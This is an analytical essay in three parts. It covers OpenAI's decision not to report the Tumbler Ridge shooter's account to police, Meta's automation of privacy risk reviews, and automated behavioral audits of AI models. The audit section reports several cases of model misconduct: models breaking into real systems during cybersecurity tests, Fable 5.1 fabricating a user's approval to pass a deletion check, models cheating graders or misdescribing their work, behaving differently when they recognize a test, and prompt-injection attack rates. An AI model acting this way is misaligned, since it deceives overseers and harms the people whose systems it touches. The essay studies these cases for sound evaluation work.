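OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement may cause people and their families. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might pass conversations to the police, many people were furious, according to Al-Sibai of the news site Futurism. OpenAI had decided not to refer users who threatened only themselves, citing the "uniquely private nature" of the conversations. Someone who fears a police visit may stop confiding in the chatbot and lose a chance of being directed to help. The visit can also be dangerous if armed officers expect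 a gunman and find someone in a mental health crisis.

False reports are hard to avoid because attackers are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 300 million users, 30 of whom are planning an attack. Reviewers correctly identify 27 of the 30 and wrongly suspect one in every 100,000 of the others. They would report 27 attackers and about 3,000 harmless people, or about 111 harmless people for each attacker. Many would accept 111 needless police visits to prevent a mass shooting, but if the police could stop only one in ten of the attackers reported to them, there would be about 1,100 needless visits for each attack prevented. The threshold for reporting a user should therefore depend on how well reviewers judge threats, how bad a needless visit is, and how much the police can do with a report.

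Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, raised an objection of principle in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, asking how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

The best reply is that the police already knew about Van Rootselaar. Officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI had no evident way of knowing this, so its reviewers were judging how credible a threat was without some of the most relevant facts. An officer who knows a person's history may take seriously a report that looks weak to a company. But the police had already intervened and the shooting still happened, which limits the argument. British Columbia's claim that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy" is plausible, but nobody can establish it now.

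Threat-assessment specialists told Mother Jones (2026) about cases in which troubled people focused on violence had used chatbots, and one said that more people may be vulnerable than the field had expected. If so, chat logs could help specialists notice danger earlier. A company that bans a user without telling anyone may also lose sight of someone it has just judged alarming, as OpenAI did when Van Rootselaar moved to an account that it did not connect to her.

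Other critics are less concerned with how high the reporting threshold is than with who controls it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do once it detects alarming behavior. It also describes reported talks between Solomon and Altman about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, which would move part of the decision outside the company. The law professor Michael Geist prefers transparency to more reports to police. His *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), written after ministers had summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, discusses the balance between safety and privacy.

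A high threshold for reporting users to the police is defensible, because with a low one OpenAI would report many harmless people. But OpenAI writes, applies and revises the threshold without letting outsiders check the results, which is harder to defend. Publishing its criteria, how many accounts it refers to the police and how many it considers but does not refer would address some of that problem without exposing more users to police visits.

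### The government's response and Altman's apology

Solomon and other federal ministers met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa on February 24, 2026. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said afterwards that the government would make changes itself if the company did not make them quickly. The Logic reported that ministers were prepared to use two new bills, on privacy and online harms. O'Leary's letter followed two days later and also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Solomon said the commitments did not go far enough.

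David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities to threats. The Next Web reported that, as of late April, Canada still had no law requiring companies to report such threats, and two federal departments were reviewing the reporting rules. OpenAI could therefore reverse its new criteria at any time.

Altman wrote in a letter to the town dated April 23 that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". He did not mention that employees had urged the company to do so. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

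### The lawsuits

The mother of a badly injured student sued in British Columbia in March 2026, and seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April. On September 2, thirty people who were at the shooting, including students and teachers, filed the complaints that accuse Lehane's team, though Lehane is not a defendant. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

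British Columbia had announced in July that it would also sue, and on September 21 it said it had filed suit in California. The suit alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that the company's leadership refused, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. That allegation goes further than the Journal's report, in which only some of the employees involved urged a referral. OpenAI responded with a brief statement of sympathy and promised to cooperate with governments and the police.

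OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the victims' cases. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes motions in which the company argued that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools, and that the witnesses and records are in the province. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the reason for suing in California was that the decision not to report the account was made in the United States.

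British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, and the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

On December 3, a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT sealed. Corley found the company had not shown that the US law protecting electronic communications applies to ChatGPT, and noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She ordered the conversations released on December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

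Anyone who uses the logs to judge the June 2025 decision will have to set aside whatever Van Rootselaar wrote after the ban, because the reviewers could not have seen it. The earlier conversations may show how strong the warning was. The plaintiffs will need OpenAI's internal messages and the version of the standard in force that month to learn who refused to pass the warning on and whether the criteria left them a choice.

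## Meta's automated review of product risks

Before Meta launches a new feature, it checks whether the feature could violate people's privacy, harm children or help false claims spread. Until 2025, people did almost all of this work. Meta has since automated much of it with a system that starts from a questionnaire, and the employees who want to launch the feature fill it in.

### How people reviewed new features

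An earlier edition of Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, covering 2024, describes the older process. Privacy experts from several departments assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch. They applied eight broad expectations, such as collecting as little data as possible and using it only for a stated purpose. If they and the product team disagreed, the dispute went to product and policy leaders and ultimately to the chief executive. Meta reviewed about 1,400 products, features and data practices a month, and had already automated part of the work by reusing past reviews of similar projects.

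Phrases like "as little data as possible" gave the experts considerable discretion, and the executives who settled disputes had more.

In February 2025, The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* reported that executives thought the reviews slowed launches. According to an internal post, privacy teams would have less power to delay a product, and product teams would have the final say on which privacy risks were acceptable. Three months later, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents obtained by the US broadcaster NPR, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of all its risk assessments. An employee told the reporters that the change had been under way since April.

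Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, described the 90% figure as the share of cases in which Meta would automate reviews and give product teams more say. The figure seems to combine these two changes, so it doesn't show how many outcomes depend on software and how many on the product team's own judgment.

### From questionnaire to launch

According to a slide that Allyn and Bond saw, a product team in the new process answers a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team must verify that it has met those requirements.

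The people who wrote the questions exercise judgment first, because they choose which facts the system receives. If no question covers a risk, the system may never receive information about it. Allyn and Bond do not say who wrote the questions.

The product team then decides how to answer. Some answers require judgment, such as whether a feature could put children in contact with strangers, while others don't, such as whether it stores phone numbers. Dutch officials had the same kind of influence over their computers' decisions, but unlike the product team, they weren't trying to launch a product.

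A team can also be honestly mistaken about its own product. In its *Order to Show Cause* of May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Meta of misleading parents about Messenger Kids, a chat app for children under 13. Meta had said that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors let other people into group chats and video calls. If a questionnaire had asked about this before launch, the team would presumably have answered that only approved contacts could join. Human reviewers who relied on the team's description would have made the same mistake.

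The people who write the decision rules determine what follows from each answer. The current edition of Meta's update describes "hundreds" of reusable requirements, such as deleting a user's data within a certain period when the user asks. People chose that period and the products the requirement covers. When a new kind of product falls outside the existing requirements, as some AI features do, senior specialists decide what to do and Meta turns their decisions into new requirements. One judgment can then apply to many later products, much as one judgment about an image led to the removal of thousands of Pins at Pinterest.

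Manual review used to be the default, but now the product team decides whether a person reviews its own project. According to the slide, some projects get manual review, including those that involve new risks or where the team wants more feedback. The team's choice is probably the most important decision in the process, because it determines whether an independent expert sees the feature before launch. The old route to the chief executive is also much less useful now, because it began with an expert who disagreed with the team.

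The last step relies less on what the team reports, because Meta has built checks into its engineering tools to confirm that products meet the requirements. These checks can show that a team carried out a requirement, but not that the system selected the right one.

### How one answer changes the route

Suppose a team at Instagram builds a feature that tells users when someone they follow is at the same concert. This feature, like the questions and rules that follow, is invented.

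One question is, "Does this feature use location data in a new way?" The product manager answers no, because the app has collected location data for years and users already tag their posts with places. The software finds no new risk and lists two standard requirements: deleting the location data after 30 days and letting users turn the feature off. The team does both and launches on Friday.

Another manager might have answered yes, because the app had never before shared a user's current location. Under the rules, that answer sends the project to a reviewer. The reviewer asks who can follow whom and realizes that a stalker could use the feature to find a victim. She requires that it be off by default and unavailable to anyone under 18. The launch is delayed three weeks, and far fewer people use the feature.

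Both answers are honest because the word "new" is open to interpretation. The person who wrote the question gave the managers that discretion, perhaps without noticing. If the question had been "Can another user learn where someone is right now?", both managers would have said yes.

An audit might also miss the problem. An auditor who reads only the form will see that the software responded correctly to a "no". The auditor would have to try the feature to discover that the answer was doubtful.

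### The dispute over low-risk decisions

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. A good argument for sorting projects this way is that a company reviewing more than a thousand changes a month cannot study every small adjustment as closely as a new product for teenagers, and experts who try will have less time for difficult cases. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI. She added that people would have to keep such systems in check.

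The internal documents also show that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. A sensitive subject would therefore not guarantee a human review. This is consistent with Meta's statement, since a change to teenagers' accounts can be trivial. For a human review to take place, a person or system must first rate the risk as high or recognize the issue as new, based mainly on the product team's own answers.

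Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking and missed significant risks. Allyn and Bond report that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Meta says privacy is a core part of its engineers' performance evaluations. Both can be true, but the pressure to launch quickly is stronger, because a late launch is obvious and a risk left off the form may never be discovered.

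The critics were predicting harm in May 2025, when the system was weeks old, and none of those Allyn and Bond quote named a harmful feature it had approved. Their argument about incentives is still strong, because even perfect decision rules would give the wrong result if they started from a wrong answer.

Child safety groups and other campaigners took the matter to Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, in a letter published by the Molly Rose Foundation (2025). British law requires platforms to assess the risks of their services, and the campaigners asked Ofcom to declare that assessments produced wholly or mostly by automation would not normally be good enough. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta integrity lead, was one of the signers. Ofcom replied that companies should tell it who completed, reviewed and approved each assessment, according to The Guardian's *UK campaigners raise alarm over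 report of Meta plan to use AI* (2025).

Meta accused the campaigners of misstating its approach. "We are not using AI to make decisions about risk," a spokesperson told The Guardian, describing a tool that helps teams identify which legal and policy requirements apply to a product. About a week earlier, the company had told NPR that it was automating low-risk decisions. The two statements are compatible if the automation consists of fixed rules that Meta doesn't count as AI, or if Meta doesn't regard identifying requirements as a decision about risk. The second explanation is hard to accept, because a team can launch a feature unchanged when the tool finds that no requirement applies, and that finding is in effect a decision that the risk is acceptable.

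An internal announcement said that decision-making and oversight for the European Union would remain with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. This does not establish how much that office automates.

### Staff cuts and a larger role for AI

In October 2025, Protti told employees that Meta would cut jobs in its risk organization because it was replacing individual manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process. More than 100 people lost their jobs, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), relaying a New York Times report. AI would now review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review products with high or new risks. The cut was small compared with the more than 3,000 employees Meta had earlier counted as working mainly on privacy, but it mostly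 affected reviewers.

Protti's memo called the automated decisions "routine", according to excerpts in Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*. He said standardization had made them routine. Standardization also came before automation in the Dutch grant office. A decision becomes routine once someone has determined in advance which differences between cases matter.

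By March 2026, Meta was describing a larger role for the software. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that the system fills in key documents in advance, scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. He wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He wrote that in most cases AI makes a first pass and experts double-check it, and that people still make the rules for how Meta uses and oversees the AI.

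If the documents that the software fills in include the questionnaire, part of the product team's discretion has moved again, this time to the software. The manager with the concert feature might open the form, find "no" already entered under location data and leave it there. The software could also improve the answers by detecting in the code a use of location data that the team had forgotten, or an error like the ones in Messenger Kids.

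The experts' double-checking could be a substantial safeguard, but Protti does not say whether it happens before launch, how many cases it covers or how often an expert changes the result. Without that rate, or any account of what the experts look at, outsiders cannot tell a careful review from a quick approval.

Meta now reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, over a quarter more than the earlier edition of its update reported. If it automated 90% of those reviews, people would handle about 180 a month. In May 2026 the company laid off about 8,000 employees, around 10% of its workforce, and NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) reported that the roles of another 7,000 would change. Those figures cover the whole company, so they do not show how many risk reviewers remain.

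### The privacy agreement with the FTC

Meta cannot abolish its privacy reviews. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 privacy order, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) imposed stricter terms for 20 years. Meta must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and document its decisions. The FTC does not specify in its summaries of this duty whether a person must make each decision. Automating the reviews therefore doesn't appear to break the agreement in itself, though a review that regularly missed privacy risks might.

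The order protects users' information and does not require Meta to check whether a feature will spread falsehoods or expose teenagers to violent content. The word "integrity" in the order refers to protecting data from destruction, corruption or falsification. Meta therefore has more freedom under the order to change its integrity reviews than its privacy reviews.

Meta must also record any known safeguards it decided not to use, and why. An auditor can use these records to see where somebody exercised discretion. A system that only matches answers to existing requirements might produce few such records, since nobody has to consider an alternative.

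Human review did not guarantee quality. The consulting firm Protiviti, an outside assessor, examined the privacy program's first six months under the order, when people still did nearly all the reviewing. It found the main elements in place, but also gaps and weaknesses that required substantial further work. The FTC blacked out the findings on privacy review in the public version of its 2023 document. It proposed to bar Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program had no material gaps, which would have let someone outside the company hold up a launch. The proposal was still pending in January 2025, when the FTC issued a decision on its authority to modify the order.

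The chief executive is personally accountable for the program. In *FTC Agreement Brings Rigorous New Standards for Protecting Your Privacy* (2019), Facebook promised that he would sign quarterly certifications that its privacy controls were working. Zuckerberg cannot examine some 5,400 reviews a quarter, so he can only vouch for the process. The outside assessor has to look further, because the FTC barred it from relying mainly on what the company's management says. A file of completed questionnaires should not be enough to satisfy the assessor that Meta's low-risk products are low-risk.

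## Automated testing of model behavior: what people choose and what models score

Unlike a product team at Meta, which can describe what its new feature does, the people who train a language model can't say in advance how it will behave, so they have to try it out in many situations. Developers increasingly use other models to run these trials and score the results. The trials measure how a model tends to behave, whereas tests for capability thresholds measure what it could do.

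In automated red-teaming, software searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced the method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), where one model wrote test questions for a chatbot and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. In an automated behavioral audit, which is broader, a tester model stages whole situations, often with simulated colleagues and software, and a judge model scores the tested model's behavior against written criteria.

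### From a seed instruction to a published finding

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an open-source audit tool called Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short description of the situation the tester should create. Here is an invented example: "The model keeps the accounts of a small charity and discovers that it paid the wrong supplier last week. See whether it tells the treasurer."

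The tester turns this into a scene by giving the tested model its role, writing the treasurer's emails and making up the payment software's output. If the conversation is unproductive, the tester can try something else from an earlier point. Suppose the tested model corrects the payment but mentions it only in the last line of a long monthly summary, and the judge reads the transcript and gives it 4 out of 10 for deception. People then read the most interesting transcripts and revise the scenarios.

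| Step | Who does it | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Writing seed instructions | Mostly people | Which situations to test |
| Staging the conversation | Tester model | Which model is the tester and what it may do |
| Responding | Tested model | Which version to test, with which safeguards |
| Scoring | Judge model | What counts as misbehavior and how the criteria describe it |
| Counting | Software | The cut-off and the counting rule |
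| Reading | People, helped by models | Which transcripts to open |
| Reporting | People | Which findings to publish |

A developer that starts with a ready-made list still chooses how much of it to use. Petri now comes with more than 170 seed instructions, and a user can run all or only some of them, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Meridian Labs develops the current version with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

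### Which situations to test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes a much larger audit. The two are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on each model it compared, using about 2,100 scenario descriptions that people had largely written by hand. That is nearly double the roughly 1,150 descriptions that a third-party summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, reports for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

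The judge scored almost every transcript on several dozen dimensions, whatever its subject, so it checked even a conversation about personal finances for harmful sexual content and political propaganda. An average score therefore depends on how many scenarios gave the tested model a chance to show the behavior being scored. If Anthropic added a thousand routine chats, most averages for misbehavior would fall without any change in the model. Anthropic therefore warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret and that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

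Figures elsewhere in the card show how much the choice of situation matters. A classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 for misusing login credentials in a fixed set of older training environments, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes across the model's full training mix. Anthropic then built a test in which the model met a login screen without being given a password, and in every run the model tried to guess one. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, which explains some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the situations.

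Anthropic lists seven potential blind spots in its audit. Some are technical, such as flaws in its simulated computers that can reveal the test to the model, and a tester that plays all the other agents in a team but may not behave as real agents would. Others result from decisions about where to put effort. Most sessions are in English, few are very long, and the audit does not look for subtle misbehavior after someone has broken through a model's safeguards. Anthropic seeds only a few sessions with real work from inside the company, to avoid fitting the audit too closely to one situation.

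The last item on the list is impossible tasks, which a model can complete only by breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated computer it works on. Anthropic already covered some of these but wanted to cover more. It had reason to worry about containment because AISI had reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs. The model's actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that outside evaluators caught such cases and its internal evaluations did not. It added scenarios and scores for attempted escapes to the audit of Mythos 5.1. The card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, has a separate section on impossible tasks, according to the list of contents in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

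### What counts as misbehavior

The judge model's criteria leave it a good deal of discretion. Anthropic defines overrefusal as refusing requests that are not, "on balance", likely to cause harm, and it penalizes a model for ignoring "appropriate" constraints. Programmers could not have turned these phrases into a decision tree. A judge model can apply them, but it has to weigh each case itself, and people see only the resulting score unless they read its reasons.

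People also decided which dimensions to treat as faults. The card lists whistleblowing, which it defines as unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing, among "concerning or surprising" behaviors. Someone who had lost money to a fraud might think better of a model that leaked the evidence. Anthropic has good reasons to disagree, since a model can misread a situation or be tricked into a false accusation, but no scoring method could make this value judgment for it.

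Small differences in definition can change a rate greatly. By another Claude model's count, Mythos 5.1 tried to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials in roughly 20% of coding episodes during training. Anthropic cautions that whether such an attempt is bad often depends on the context. Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating, so that training reinforced the behavior, in about 0.06% of episodes in a large family of coding environments. The two sets of environments may not be identical, but the difference in definition clearly accounts for most of the more than 300-fold gap.

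People often can't settle the grading criteria until they have seen what a model does. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automated graders. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, which the researchers called "criteria drift". Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits this finding. While reading training transcripts, its staff noticed that some computer-use environments were rewarding destructive shortcuts. They then audited every computer-use environment, found that about half encouraged cheating or made it possible, and removed those from future training runs. The environments had passed earlier checks because the older, weaker models doing the checking had not found the shortcuts.

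Revising criteria in this way improves a test, but its new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. A developer can solve this by also running the new version on old models, as Anthropic does within each card. Scores from two cards are comparable only if the scenarios, the tester and the judge all stayed the same.

### How the counting rule sets the headline

Suppose a model fails in 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. A developer that divides failures by attempts will report 1%. If the developer instead makes 100 attempts at each scenario and counts the scenario as a failure when any attempt produces one, it will report 63%, because

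1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With 200 attempts the figure would be 87%. The rate per attempt suits mistakes that each do limited harm, while the rate per scenario is more informative about an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

In its tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read while it works, Anthropic reports the attacker's success rate both per attempt and per scenario. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against models operating a computer, with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and five times against Claude Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better than Opus 5 per attempt (0.07% against 0.18%) but worse per scenario (two of 14 against one). Anthropic considers the difference between the attempt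 rates too small to distinguish from noise, but a less careful company could have picked whichever measure favored its new model.

The choice of attacker can also reverse a ranking, by margins too large to be noise. Gray Swan tested the models on 40 coding scenarios with an existing attacker and then with a stronger one that it had trained for longer. The figures are for models without the extra safeguard that screens for injected instructions.

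| Model | Earlier attacker, by attempt | Earlier attacker, by scenario | Stronger attacker, by attempt | Stronger attacker, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks more than three times as safe as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. Readers also can't calculate the share of scenarios broken from the success rate per attempt, or the reverse. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had an independent 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios. Nine withstood every attempt, so the weaknesses were concentrated in the other 31.

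Most of the figures for Fable 5.1 in this table also describe a different model. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier detects a risky request, the request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, this happened to 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% figure is a fair measure of the product, since users get the same fallback, but readers can learn little from it about the new model. It also depends on how cautiously Anthropic sets the classifier, and the company chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1.

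In *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike quantities or rely on poor measurements. Anthropic acknowledges one such problem in a benchmark that includes other companies' models. Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but tested the other models in their publicly available versions, which may have had additional protection. Gray Swan also found that runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had let the models reason first, because a default setting had changed.

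### How the cut-off changes a failure rate

The same difficulty arises when a developer turns judge scores into a rate. In a hypothetical audit, two models each go through 100 sessions, and a judge scores every transcript for deception, with 10 as the worst score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts scored 2 | 72 | 86 |
| Transcripts scored 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Transcripts scored 7 | 9 | 3 |
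| Transcripts scored 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Failure rate if 5 or more counts | 28% | 14% |
| Failure rate if 7 or more counts | 13% | 11% |
| Failure rate if 9 or more counts | 4% | 8% |
| Average score | 3.18 | 2.80 |

Model B's measured rate of deception is half of Model A's if the developer counts every doubtful case, but twice Model A's if the developer counts only the most serious cases. Someone has to decide whether many small evasions are worse than a few serious lies.

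People who report an average don't have to choose a cut-off, but they still make the same decision without stating it. Here the average favors Model B, which told more serious lies. Anthropic's audit scores are averages over about 4,100 sessions, so scoring one transcript 10 instead of 1 raises the result by about 0.002, too little to notice on a chart. Publishing the full distribution of scores, or at least the number of very high ones, would let readers apply their own cut-off.

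### Whether judge models agree with people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study, found that GPT-4's choices between two chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That study covered ordinary helpfulness rather than safety. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) examined safety and found that changing the style of harmful replies could raise the share that model judges wrongly passed as safe by as much as 24 percentage points.

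Overall agreement, like YouTube's 98.9% accuracy, is a poor measure when failures are rare. A developer needs to know how often the judge flags transcripts that people consider deceptive. Anthropic does not report this figure in its account of the audit. It could get one by having people score a random sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's scores, or by planting transcripts whose correct score it already knows.

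Claude Mythos 5 judged Mythos 5.1's behavior and was also one of its two testers. The other tester was a variant of Mythos 5 that its developers had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Using one model as both tester and judge could leave some problems undetected. If Mythos 5 does not consider a certain kind of half-truth deceptive, it is less likely to create a situation that invites one and less likely to mark it down when judging.

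Anthropic tested whether Claude models favor Claude when grading. It had them grade transcripts of unacceptable behavior and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced the text. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient toward Claude by about 0.1 points out of 10, and was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this sort. Mythos 5, the actual judge, therefore had no clear bias. A difference of 0.1 would matter little in a comparison among Claude models, but it could affect a close comparison with a competitor's model.

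Human readers also make mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running the newer Claude Fable 5.2 through a set of tests for cheating. An automated grader marked some runs as cheating. After skimming them and seeing the model's explanations, peralice suspected that the grader had bugs. A closer reading showed that the grader was right and that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. A hurried reader would have believed the model and overruled the grader. A study that compares automated graders with quick human ratings could count such cases as the grader's errors.

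### When the tested model recognizes the test

An audit is much less useful if the model can tell it is being audited and behaves differently as a result. Anthropic looked for training episodes in which Mythos 5.1 wrote about a grader that its instructions had not mentioned. Most of the long coding episodes contained such remarks at the start of reinforcement learning, when a model learns from rewards. The rate was about 5% at the end of training in environments concerned with alignment, honesty and harm. Anthropic considers awareness of grading more worrying in those environments because it could undermine oversight.

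A model may also recognize a test without writing about it, so Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In one audit session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it. It declined to make major decisions for the user and kept recommending friends and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned a test, but the tool's output included the phrase "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The session can't show whether the model would have given a real user the same advice. In other sessions, the tool's output suggested that the model had recognized a fake environment, yet it took unauthorized actions anyway, so recognizing a test does not always make a model look better than it is.

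Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version of Mythos on November 9. The new system card reported evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic counted those with 6 or more, where internal evidence linked awareness of a test to something the model did. Scores of 2 to 5 covered weak evidence and also awareness with no visible effect on the model's actions, so Mythos 5.2 may have recognized the test in well over 43% of transcripts.

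cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Without an estimate, a better audit score for Mythos 5.2 could mean that the model behaves better or that it recognizes more tests. A small experiment by peralice suggests that the effect can be large. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and an unusually blunt hint, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Anthropic could run the same comparison across its own audit with modest effort. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness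 might be more common than the company believed.

### Why developers automate, and what people still read

People could not do this work by hand. Researchers who build such tests themselves have to construct the environments, run the model, read the transcripts and add up the results. Anthropic designed Petri to automate much of that. Automation lets a developer test every new model in thousands of situations and rerun the audit after each change in training. The developer can also repeat the situations on older models, though not word for word, since the tester improvises. Automation also spares people from reading or writing large amounts of material about abuse, suicide and violence. The developer still needs people to check some of the worst transcripts, but far fewer people than if they also had to find those transcripts.

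Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which models, connected to the internet by mistake, had broken into real computer systems. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, which would take a person about 77 working years at one minute each. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

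The first search missed the fourth incident because it did not include the transcripts where the incident occurred, so no improvement to the judge would have helped. In the wider search, people again chose what the first scan should look for, and an incident without those signs would not have reached Claude.

For the assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts that the evaluations generated. Models helped to review the rest. Anthropic says it chose the transcripts for human reading "by a variety of means". Readers can find serious cases and false alarms among the highest-scoring transcripts, but they can find what the judge model misses only if their sample includes low-scoring ones.

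Software that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models found a case in which Fable 5.1 made up a user's approval for a deletion. A check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model satisfied it by supplying an approving quotation that the user had never written. Anyone who looked only at the approval record would have concluded that a person made the decision. Anthropic found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

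### Which findings reach the report

Few people read a system card of more than 200 pages, so the summary matters. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The audit supports this kind of comparison, but "low" is harder to justify, given Anthropic's later warning about absolute scores.

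Anthropic checked its selection of findings for the Mythos 5.1 card by giving Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many internal discussion channels, then asking whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important. The staff who wrote the prompt told Mythos 5 to leave out competitively sensitive information, details that might help people misuse the model, and claims the company could not yet support. Mythos 5 called the draft "accurate and unusually candid" but had reservations about what it left out. Staff had grouped a sandbox incident reported by an outside partner with two other observations that the card covered only in aggregate. The draft also omitted a borderline audit result and some audit gaps staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors.

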